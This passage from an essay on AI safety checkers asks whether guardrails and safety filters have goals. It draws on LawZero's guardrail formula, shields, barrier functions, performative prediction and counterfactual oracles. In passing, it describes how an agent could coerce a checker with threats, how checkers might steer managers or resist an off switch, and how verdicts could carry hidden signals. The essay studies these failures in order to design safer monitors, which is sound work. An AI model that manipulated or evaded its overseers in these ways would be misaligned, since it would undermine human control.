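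The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right while the first is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that accepts anything at least 80% as good as the best alternative. Suppose the agent submits three clean-up plans, which would keep 100, 80 and 120 records. The cut-off is 96, so the checker passes the first and third and blocks the second. If a plan that keeps 60 records replaces the one that keeps 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the second plan passes. A single ranking can't produce both results, because it would have to place the 80-record plan below the 100-record plan in the first case, and changing the third plan wouldn't alter that order.

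These limits don't apply to the gimmicky function because it counts the whole situation as part of each outcome, including the list of alternatives and the checker's identity. No outcome then occurs in two different situations, so the function never has to be consistent across situations.

Defenders of consequentializing usually respond to the first limit by letting the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person. Brown replies that this replaces a single good that everyone ought to maximize with a different good for each person. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) disputes this and defends a form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes in first-personal terms, which it presents as agent-neutral and compatible with constraints. The safety of a checker doesn't depend on who is right. If Brown is right, some standards aren't goals even in the formal sense. If his critics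 are right, the backup rule may be a goal in that sense, but the function that represents it is still U-now.

### What the utility function counts

A critic can therefore insist that the lookup has the goal of returning the correct verdict now. U-now is short, isn't contrived, and agrees with the lookup on every command, but it gives a system very different reasons than U-total does.

Suppose the agent proposes a command that would destroy one folder without a backup and also put the emergency script under the checker's control. Under U-total, passing the command scores higher, because the checker could then block the script's five deletions. The same reasoning would favour any verdict that gave the checker more authority, kept the manager from switching it off or influenced which commands it received next month. Under U-now, blocking scores 1 and passing scores 0, no matter how much authority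 the checker gains or what else happens afterwards.

Of the two, only U-total sets a goal in the sense that matters for safety, because it rewards the checker for something its verdict may cause. U-now rewards the checker for the verdict itself, so the checker has no later event to bring about. LawZero's consequence-invariance applies a related idea to the training of predictors.

U-now would not make every system safe. A planner that could act before giving its verdict might seize computing time from other programs to finish searching the index, or resist a shutdown for the few seconds it needed. Designers can limit this by allowing the checker to do nothing except give its verdict. Scoring a learned checker with U-now during training also would not guarantee that it ends up with that function. *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* (Halberstadt, 2021) argues that a system need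 not adopt the function that evaluates it.

### The cost of refusing to trade

In the emergency script case, the checker that applies the constraint saves the drawings and loses five other folders. The general puzzle is how it can be rational, if violations of a rule are so objectionable, to forbid a violation that would leave fewer of them overall. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The paradox is closely associated with Samuel Scheffler, who discusses it in an essay added to the revised edition of his book *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler 1994). Philosophers disagree about exactly what is paradoxical, and Bruns (2021) distinguishes readings that focus on goals, preferences, values and reasons.

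According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradox assumes that acts are wrong because of their bad results and that bad results to different people add up, and Nozick rejects both assumptions. He thought that each person has a separate life, so a benefit to others doesn't make up for the harm to the person sacrificed. That is a serious defence of constraints that protect people, but it doesn't apply to folders, because the company owns all six and would sensibly give up one to keep five.

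A designer who still wants the constraint needs another reason, and the best is probably that a checker willing to trade can be blackmailed. An agent that wanted to delete the drawings could fill the disk itself, so that blocking its command would set off the script. The minimizing checker would then pass the command. A constrained checker would ignore the threat, so the agent would gain nothing by making it. A constrained checker also doesn't have to forecast remote effects, which it may get badly wrong, and it leaves the trade to the IT manager, who may know another way to free space.

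Some exceptions don't require weighing one violation against another. Nozick considered allowing people to cross certain moral boundaries if they fully compensated whoever they affected. Similarly, the company could let the agent delete the only copy of something if the supplier had guaranteed a replacement. The checker can confirm the guarantee for each command without counting losses elsewhere.

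Obeying a constraint is much harder to accept when lives are at stake. Suppose a checker oversees an agent that operates a dam, and its rule forbids releasing water that would flood a house. After a week of rain, a release would flood one empty farmhouse, but without it the dam would burst and flood a town. Hardly anyone would want the checker to block the release. Nozick himself left open whether constraints give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

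The designers could add an exception for cases where blocking would flood at least 100 times as many houses as passing. The checker would then have to forecast the effects of its verdict, and an agent that couldn't blackmail it by threatening to flood five houses might succeed by threatening 100. The checker would apply a constraint in ordinary cases but minimize violations in the largest ones, where a wrong forecast or a successful threat would do the most damage. Alternatively, the designers could keep the constraint and have the checker alert an engineer whenever it blocks a release, but this works only if she answers before the dam bursts.

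## From a forecast of harm to a verdict

A checker that has only a forecast, such as the 2% risk of losing the folder of delivery notes, still has to pass or block the command. That decision depends on somebody's preferences, but they may belong to the people who set the checker up, although critics claim that the checker needs its own. The preferences may also be about mistakes rather than the state of the world.

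### From 2% to "block"

The IT manager makes one value choice before the agent proposes anything, when she decides what counts as harm. Suppose she chooses the permanent loss of a record. Then a deletion that only makes old files slower to find does not count as harm, even if it annoys the accountant.

When the agent proposes to delete the delivery notes, the predictor estimates the risk at 0.02. This step needs no value judgement, because the estimate is good if about 2% of such deletions end in a loss, regardless of how much anyone values the notes.

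The manager must also compare two mistakes. If the checker blocks a deletion that would have done no damage, she has to deal with a false alarm. If it passes one that destroys the folder, the company suffers a missed harm. Passing the command costs *p* × C_missed harm on average, where *p* is the forecast, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. Blocking is at least as cheap when

*p* ≥ C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_missed harm).

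If she thinks losing the folder is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The expected harm is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 from passing the command and 0.98 from blocking it, so the checker should block it. A colleague who thinks the loss is only 19 times as bad gets a threshold of 5%. For him, the expected harm is 0.38 from passing the command and still 0.98 from blocking it, so he would pass it. The two managers can therefore want opposite verdicts even if they agree about everything to do with the backups.

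In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gave the threshold in a general form and showed how to avoid cost tables that make no economic sense. Lecture slides from LMU Munich show that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. Only the relative size of the costs matters, so the manager needn't put a price in euros on either mistake. The slides also show that the less probable answer can be the better one to give, as it is here, where the checker blocks a command that is 98% likely to be harmless.

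This calculation is easy to get wrong. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, has an example about bank loans in which rejecting a good borrower costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs 5. It gives the threshold as 1/5 and cites Elkan. But 1/5 is the threshold for the odds of default, which corresponds to a probability of 1/6. A bank that used 1/5 as the probability threshold would lend to an applicant with an 18% chance of defaulting, although by its own costs it should refuse.

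Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Engineers who leave it at the software's default of 50% treat a lost folder as exactly as bad as an interruption, whether or not they mean to. Bengio and colleagues accepted this in their 2025 proposal, in which the guardrail would allow or refuse an action "based on our risk tolerances".

So the critics are right that getting from 0.02 to "block" requires a value judgement. But the manager made that judgement when she chose 1%. The checker only compares the two numbers, and neither depends on whether she buys the second backup server.

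### Doubling the weight on one class

Developers can also build the comparison of mistakes into the predictor's training, where it is harder to see. The double weighting that Fornasiere and colleagues count as a preference does this.

Suppose it learned from the company's records, which include 100 deletions much like this one, and two of them ended in a loss. Ordinary training leads it to estimate 2%. If the developers give losses double weight, training counts the two losses as four, and the estimate becomes 4/(4 + 98), or about 3.9%. In general, a weight of *w* turns a forecast *p* into

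*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

The effect is simpler in terms of odds, which here go from 2:98 to 4:98. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by ln *w*, whatever the original forecast was. Doubling the weight raises them by 0.69.

Because the shift is constant, moving the threshold would achieve the same thing. A 5% threshold applied to the doubled forecasts blocks the same commands as a threshold of about 2.6% applied to the original ones. The colleague who thinks a loss is 19 times as bad as an interruption would also arrive at 2.6% if he decided it was 38 times as bad. Doubling the weight on losses therefore has the same effect as treating a missed loss as twice as bad.

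The doubled weight sets a preference between errors, because during training it penalizes an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high. Goal-directedness, as Fornasiere and colleagues define it, requires a preference between outcomes in the environment, and the weighted classifier has no such preference about lost records. It forecasts more losses than will happen, and its 3.9% forecast stays the same whether a block would lead to a new server or to the checker's removal. So the example seems to be a poor one by their own definition. The developers who chose the weight have a preference, but the weighting doesn't make the classifier favour a world with fewer losses.

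The weight may not even express the developers' preference. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier depends on error costs and class frequencies only through a single ratio, in which each class's frequency is multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it. Doubling the cost of missing a loss therefore has the same effect as doubling how common losses are relative to safe deletions. If the company's records came from a period with unusually good backup tapes, and the odds of a loss have doubled since, the developers could double the weight to make the forecast accurate. The same line of code can record a value judgement or correct a bias in the data, and an auditor would have to ask the developers which they intended.

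LawZero still has a good reason to keep such weights out of its predictor, because other people may rely on the numbers. An accountant who used the weighted forecast to budget for replacing lost records would expect to replace 39 in every 1,000 when the true figure is 20. A threshold leaves the forecast unchanged and gives the manager a single number to debate. Elkan was cautious for more practical reasons. He argued that changing the balance of examples in the training data has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce, and he recommended making decisions from the estimated probabilities instead.

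Doubling the weight on losses is exactly equivalent to moving the threshold only if the classifier can fit the true probabilities. A model too small to do this has to be inaccurate about some commands, and the doubled weight may change which ones.

### LawZero's formula

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues put the value judgements outside the predictor. The designers describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language and choose a threshold, α. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and the probability of H if the system withholds it. The guardrail then computes the difference in log-odds:

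Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If Δ is at least α, the system withholds the answer. When the system is a guardrail on an agent, withholding means blocking a command and releasing means allowing it.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event the designers have marked as harmful, so the system returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

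LawZero calls 30% "clearly much too high", but under the formula the verdict depends on how much the answer raises the risk. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by 3.75, which is a large rise. If the user could easily learn the same thing from a textbook, the risk without an answer might be 29%. The rise would then be only 0.05, and the guardrail would release the figure unless α were tiny. The designers have chosen to count only the harm the system adds, not harm that would probably happen anyway. Many people would make the same choice, but others would not want to help with a poisoning even if the poisoner had a textbook.

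Using log-odds is a value choice as well, as two hypothetical releases show.

| Change in the risk of H | Rise in log-odds | Rise in percentage points | Extra harms in 1,000 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 2.31 | 0.9 | 9 |
| From 30% to 50% | 0.85 | 20 | 200 |

With α set at 1, the guardrail withholds the answer that would cause nine extra harms and releases the one that would cause 200. A manager who multiplied the added risk by the severity of the harm would consider the second answer about 22 times as bad. Log-odds are a lenient measure for a harm that is already common, but they make more sense if H is a catastrophe that is normally very unlikely. At such low probabilities, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds means that the risk has grown about tenfold, and designers may well want to stop anything that increases it that much.

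If the developers doubled the weight on H in training, both of the predictor's log-odds would rise by 0.69 and the difference between them would stay the same. Under the formula, the weighting that Fornasiere and colleagues offer as an example of a preference would therefore have no effect on the verdicts of LawZero's own guardrail.

Designers choose one more number, which Bengio and colleagues call A_safe. It limits how much the system may raise the log-odds of H over its whole deployment, compared with never answering. They need it because α applies to each release separately, and small increases can accumulate. Suppose α is 0.5 and the system releases 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.1. If the increases add up, a risk of 0.1% grows to about 13%, even though no single answer comes near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that α alone doesn't guarantee the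 overall limit, so somebody has to check or assume that each deployment stays within it.

They suggest dividing the permitted total among the releases, perhaps by keeping a running account. The guardrail might then pass an answer on Monday and withhold an identical one on Friday because other answers had used up the permitted total. Subtracting each increase from a total needs no goal, just as a parking garage needs none to turn cars away when it is full. But if the guardrail withheld Monday's answer to leave room for a more useful one on Friday, it would be planning.

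Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H because the choice is normative. They call this very difficult, and add that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They think an imperfect H is good enough for them because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system, not what the predictor learns. But the company using the guardrail would still suffer from its mistakes.

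### When "block" is not the safe answer

All of this assumes, as Bengio and colleagues explicitly say, that little can go wrong when the system withholds. Their formula measures only what a release adds, so it suits situations where withholding is the cautious option and is followed by inaction. They say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding carries its own risk, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action.

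The cost-ratio threshold similarly assumes that blocking a dangerous command costs nothing. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and a full disk would stop tonight's payroll. Any block now adds a cost three times that of an ordinary interruption, even if the command is dangerous. Blocking then costs (1 − *p*) + 3 on average and passing costs 99*p*, so the threshold rises from 1% to 4%. The deletion of the delivery notes, with its 2% risk, should now go ahead.

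A checker that kept the old threshold would make the wrong decision by the manager's own standards. She could instead have it consider the consequences of each block, but then its verdicts would depend on their own effects. The simplest solution is for someone else to do the forecasting and make blocking harmless beforehand, for example by reserving disk space for payroll.

An aircraft has no safe default like leaving the files where they are, because a plane that stops doing anything eventually crashes. Engineers who build filters for such machines prepare a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and have the filter check that it is still possible. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such methods and compares when each one leaves the main controller alone. The designers' choice of manoeuvre can matter as much as their choice of threshold, because it determines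 what happens each time the filter intervenes.

### Whether the guardrail steers

Bengio and colleagues describe the guarded system as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They see no conflict with requiring the predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, because the guardrail is separate code that applies a criterion people wrote down and can inspect.

That is a fair distinction, but it means the guardrail can steer events. In the week described earlier, one more blocked command would persuade the manager to buy a second backup server. Suppose the designers have defined H as "the company loses at least 100 records this year", and the agent proposes to clear some temporary files that nobody needs. If the command runs, the manager doesn't buy the server and the probability of H is 30%. If the guardrail blocks it, she buys the server and the probability falls to 10%. Passing the command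 therefore raises the log-odds of H by 1.35 compared with blocking it. With α at 1, the guardrail blocks a harmless command because doing so will lead the manager to buy the server.

Both of the predictor's forecasts are honest, and there is no hidden goal, since anyone can read the definition of H. When Bengio and colleagues' formula compares release with withholding, it holds fixed how the system answers all other queries, but not what people do afterwards. If H covers the whole year, any effect on the year's losses that the predictor can foresee counts, including an effect on the manager's budget.

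The designers can avoid this by defining H more narrowly, say as "this command destroys a file that has no backup". Buying a server doesn't affect whether that happens, so the guardrail passes the command.

A verdict therefore requires preferences under both versions of H, but only the broad version gives the guardrail a goal in the strict sense. That goal comes from the designers, who might be dismayed by how the guardrail pursues it. The narrow version has a weakness, however, because some commands do no immediate damage but make later damage unavoidable.

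### What can still be done afterwards

Suppose the company has a scratch drive that the system wipes at midnight. Copying the photo archive to it takes three hours, and so does copying it back. The agent proposes to move the archive there temporarily to make room. At two in the afternoon this is safe, because the agent can bring everything back by eight. At seven in the evening it is unsafe, because the copy will finish at ten, leaving too little time to bring the whole archive back. The command deletes only files it has already copied, and the loss doesn't happen until midnight, but approving the command at seven makes that loss certain.

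Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades. An action that appears to violate no constraint can still lead to a state from which catastrophic failure is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of their field. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the distinction precise by defining two kinds of sets. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as a drone hitting a wall. A safe set contains no failure states, and a machine that starts inside it can be controlled so that it stays inside forever.

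A state can lie outside the failure set and still be unsafe. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, has no room to turn, and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it is safe at 12 metres from the wall. At 8 metres it hasn't touched anything yet, but it can't avoid crashing.

Finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot that never moves will never bump into anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that its owner may return it because it does nothing. Some prototype self-driving cars had a milder form of this problem and took the exit ramp when they couldn't find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. Engineers therefore look for the largest safe set, which contains every state from which failure can still be avoided. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter then exists in principle. It changes an action only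 if the action would take the machine out of this set. An agent behind such a filter can ignore safety and still do its task as well as the best agent that respects the limits.

A perfect filter seems to need foresight, because its verdict on each action depends on what will still be possible afterward. Whether this makes it a planner with safety as its goal depends on when the planning takes place and how much of the world the plan covers.

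### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do all the planning in advance. They treat safety as a game between the system, which chooses actions, and its environment, which responds in the worst way for the system that the designers' model allows. The system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

A computer can solve this game by working backwards. It begins with all the states that aren't failures and removes any from which the environment could force a failure on the next move, whatever the system did. It then removes any from which the environment could force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are the ones from which the system can always stay safe. The shield is a table of the actions certain to keep the game within these states.

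Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The finished shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because at 3, three seconds of the fastest outflow with the valve closed would empty it.

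The game has 602 states. Once the computer has solved it, the shield does no forecasting. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or wait for the agent to choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. For the midnight wipe, the table can have a single entry that forbids moving the archive to the scratch drive after six in the evening.

A critic could point to how researchers describe shields. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a shield as a strategy that ensures safety, adds that game theorists call this a "winning strategy", and says the goal is to stay in the safe states. Something with a winning strategy would seem to be trying to win.

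But that goal guided only the calculation that produced the table. If a plumber fitted an overflow pipe that made overflows impossible, the shield would still block the valve from opening at 94 litres, whereas a system that chose its outputs to prevent overflows would stop blocking it. The engineers would have to solve the game again to get a different shield. By the strict definition, then, the shield has no goal, although the engineers had one when they specified which states were unsafe.

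This answer is only partly reassuring, because a table can be as effective as a planner. Chess programs can play perfectly when seven or fewer pieces remain, simply by looking up the best move in a table. A shield can likewise carry out any strategy the solver found, including one that nobody would have wanted.

The water tank solver could not find a strategy that worked against the operator because its game contained only water and a valve. Suppose the engineers had included the operator and his off switch, and had counted every state with the shield switched off as unsafe. The solver would then have searched for valve settings that kept the operator away from the switch, and put any that worked into the table. Safety depends more on what the game covers than on whether the computer solves it beforehand.

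A shield also involves value judgements. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if a violation could follow according to the model. But it forbids the action however improbable the violation is, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Hsu and colleagues call this a robust guarantee, as opposed to a probabilistic one, which allows failures with some small probability δ. They think a probabilistic guarantee may suit a robot vacuum cleaner, but they worry about using one for cars, because rare and extreme events can fall within the permitted δ. The designers of a robust filter don't have to choose δ, but they do have to decide which disturbances to plan for. If the tank's inflow reaches 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the proof no longer applies.

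The method also has trouble with large problems. A disk with only 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has 2^1000 possible states, a number with more than 300 digits. Designers can often simplify the problem, because the solver needs only the details that affect the safety rule. For the archive, it needed only a clock. But someone has to know beforehand which details matter, and nobody knows that for an agent that can run any command.

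### Filters that calculate as they go

For drones and cars, which move continuously, engineers often use reachability analysis. For each state, meaning a combination of position and speed, a computer calculates a number that measures how close the machine would come to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. The states from which failure is avoidable make up the largest safe set. As with a shield, the optimization is finished before the machine starts moving, and the filter only has to look up the result.

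Control barrier functions move part of the optimization into the filter. The designers choose a function *h* that is positive inside a safe set and zero at the set's edge. The filter limits how fast *h* can decrease, and the limit tightens as *h* gets smaller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats these functions and reachability analysis as two ways to certify that a machine can remain safe.

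Suppose a warehouse cart can change speed instantly and must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Let *d* be its distance from the wall in metres, and let *h* = *d* − 1. If the designers allow *h* to shrink at a rate of at most *h* per second, the cart may approach the wall at up to *d* − 1 metres per second. At a distance of 4 metres, its limit is 3 metres per second. If the agent requests 2, the filter passes the request unchanged. If it requests 5, the filter substitutes 3, the closest permitted speed. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 2 metres and to zero at 1 metre, so the cart slows down gradually and never gets closer than 1 metre from the wall.

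The filter solves a small optimization problem many times a second, minimizing the difference between the speed the agent requested and the speed the filter allows now. If everything that optimizes has a goal, this is the filter's goal, but no later event improves its score. In this respect the filter resembles U-now, the utility function that rewards a checker only for giving the correct verdict now. If someone took down the wall without updating the map, the filter would keep slowing the cart as if the wall were still there. The designers supplied the foresight by choosing *h* so that staying within the limit now would keep the cart safe later.

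Even "the smallest correction" leaves room for a value judgement. A perfect filter of Hsu and colleagues' kind would let the cart run at 5 metres per second up to the line, then intervene once, violently, to stop it. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Princeton University reports a similar comparison between two filters for people who share control with a machine. The filter based on a barrier function gave smoother control than one that restricted people as little as possible, and people were more satisfied with it. That filter learned its measure of safety, so its designers couldn't read the measure off a formula as they could with the cart.

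Filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre do more of their planning during operation. Before passing an action, a typical one simulates the action followed by the backup manoeuvre and checks whether the machine stays safe throughout. Its verdict therefore depends on a forecast of what would happen if the action passed. But it applies a pass-or-fail test to one prepared plan and doesn't search for the verdict that would make the future safest.

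The difference is clear when failure is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues require their perfect filter to choose a safe action whenever one exists, but if none exists, the requirement doesn't favour any action over another. A system pursuing safety would still try to crash as gently as possible. Sensible designers would want the drone to do that too, so they would have to add a rule for choosing among crashes, which would bring back a ranking of outcomes.

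All these filters work with models of fairly simple physical systems. *Human-AI Safety* proposes extending them to AI systems that hold conversations, where the state would have to include what a person believes and is likely to do. In one example, a user might put the wrong kind of bowl in a microwave, so the filter changes the AI's message to specify a microwave-safe one.

That correction is helpful, but the filter would choose the new wording for its predicted effect on the reader. If its safe set covered only the next ten seconds in the kitchen, the worst result might be a fussy message. If it covered the user's safety for the next ten years, the filter would have reason to influence her job, her friends and her opinion of the filter. A checker that can only pass or block messages has much less influence than one that can rewrite them, but it still has some, because the IT manager reads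 its verdicts and may act on them.

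## Forecasting the effects of one's own verdicts

A newspaper asks an AI system how probable it is that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and it prints the answer. If the figure is low, readers leave their money where it is and the bank survives. If the figure is high, they queue at the counter, and the bank may fail because they did. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe the readers' response with a formula. When the paper prints a probability *p*, the real probability of a run becomes

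*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

At 10%, one of the brackets is zero, so the printed figure matches the real risk. The same happens at 90%. A forecast of 60% would also be correct, but it is unstable. If the paper printed 62% and kept revising the figure to match the real risk, the figure would rise to 90%, and from 58% it would fall to 10%. Complete information about the bank and its customers would therefore not determine which figure the system should print.

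A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea to machine learning under that name. In its example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a crime forecast sends police to a street and the thieves stay away. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds.

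A checker is in the newspaper's position whenever people act on its risk estimates. Suppose the file agent proposes to delete an archive from the disk, and the only backup is on an old tape. If the checker publishes a risk of 2%, the technicians keep testing and repairing the tape, and the risk is 2%. If it publishes 40%, they stop testing and repairing it, and the risk is 40%. Both estimates are accurate, but with a threshold of 5%, the checker allows the deletion if it publishes 2% and blocks it if it publishes 40%.

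### What a reward for accuracy favours

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest forecast as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is one such rule. A forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if the run happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Applied to the newspaper, the rule gives these averages:

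| Printed risk | Real risk after printing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same expected score under the rule, and a forecast of 100% gets a better one. A system that chose its forecasts for their expected score would therefore announce that a run was certain, which overstates the risk but makes a run almost certain. It could do this without any hostility to the bank, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that might. LawZero compares this to a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

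The same thing can happen when only one forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that each point the forecast rises above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. The only accurate forecast is then 75%, but the average squared error is lowest at a forecast of about 83%, when the coin actually lands heads 77% of the time. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two mechanisms in such cases, learning and steering. A forecaster can get to 75% by learning alone. Going on to 83% is steering, because the forecaster gives up some honesty to make the coin more predictable.

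This result is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an accurate one as they like. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that allows for audits of the forecaster. A rule that rewarded only agreement between the printed risk and the real risk would still let the newspaper choose among three forecasts with perfect scores.

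### Forecasts that nobody reads

An early remedy was to reward the system only when its forecast could have no effect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such a design, called a counterfactual oracle. At random times, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. For the newspaper, that forecast is a single number, the risk of a run on a day when the paper prints nothing about the bank.

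*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes and effects. The real state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence it.

A system trained only on answers that nobody reads loses accuracy when people do read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A hidden forecast had no effect, but a published one changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. If a company would otherwise make a profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have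 come true.

This design would create further difficulties for a checker. Somebody has to find out the true answer during an erasure, so to train a checker on dangerous deletions, the company would have to let some of them run. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. A company would make this mistake if it consulted another checker whenever the usual one gave no verdict.

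The more basic problem is that a guardrail must predict the effects of its answers. In LawZero's toxin example, the guardrail has to estimate the harm that answering the user would cause, but a counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody answered.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers its designers believe are safe. A checker that can only return "pass" or "block" looks like an extreme version of this design, since each verdict carries one bit of information. But answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together. If designers trust messages of at most five bits, even two oracles sending five bits each may be unsafe. The file agent's checker gives 10,000 verdicts a year, so it could in principle convey 10,000 bits to anyone who looked for a pattern in them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the reward for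 each answer not depend on anything that happens after that answer's episode ends.

### One question for every possible answer

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a dilemma. A predictor that ignores its own effects will make systematic errors, while one that takes them into account may have an incentive to choose outputs that make themselves true. They credit Armstrong and O'Rourke with the core of their solution, which is to ask the predictor only hypothetical questions during training. For many different values of *q*, it estimates how likely the event would be if its output were *q*.

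For the newspaper, a predictor trained this way would supply the first two columns of the table. The risk is 24.6% if the paper prints 30%, and 90% if it prints 90%. The predictor is asked only what the risk would be for each printed figure, which has one correct answer, and not which figure the paper should print. It can therefore describe all the effects of its own forecasts without choosing among them.

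LawZero's guardrail formula already works this way, since neither of the two forecasts it compares has to match the final verdict. The loop appears only when people see the estimate itself and respond to it, as the technicians did with the tape.

The hypothetical has to be about an action, because a block is also evidence about the command blocked. Suppose half of the commands blocked last year would have destroyed something. If the IT manager learns that a checker blocked a command yesterday, she has reason to think it was dangerous. But a predictor considering what would happen if it blocked a command now must not treat that imagined block as evidence about the command. Otherwise it would judge every command more dangerous just by considering whether to block it. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by treating each released output as an intervention, as if someone had set it from outside.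 Supposing that an output is released may change the predictor's estimates about the future but not its estimates about the past.

Learning to answer such questions is hard because the records never show what effect an unreleased forecast would have had. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It isn't clear that a predictor that had learned how forecasts move a toy market could predict how depositors respond to a newspaper's forecast.

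### Consequences asked about and consequences of answering

LawZero uses "caring" in a thin sense, in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs. This definition is hard to apply here. When an honest predictor is asked what would happen if the newspaper printed 90%, it answers "90%" because of how readers would react. The consequences of printing its forecast have influenced its answer, so the definition, taken literally, implies that the predictor cares about them.

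The definition works better if it separates the consequences that a question asks about from the consequences of answering it. The predictor's answer should depend on what readers would do if they saw 90% in the paper, but not on what the editor will do when he receives the answer. If the editor decided to throw all the answers away, an honest predictor would still give the same ones.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped three quarters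 of the time, setting off to the left would work better, and a mouse that knew this would do so. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has a consistent effect, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

By this definition, the checker with the year-long objective is an agent, because it would block different commands if blocks affected the manager differently, but the backup lookup is not. A system whose only objective was to search for a forecast that would come true and print it would also count as an agent, because it would print a different figure if readers reacted differently. The predictor that answers hypothetical questions can avoid counting as an agent, but only if the test changes the effects of its answers and not the facts they describe.

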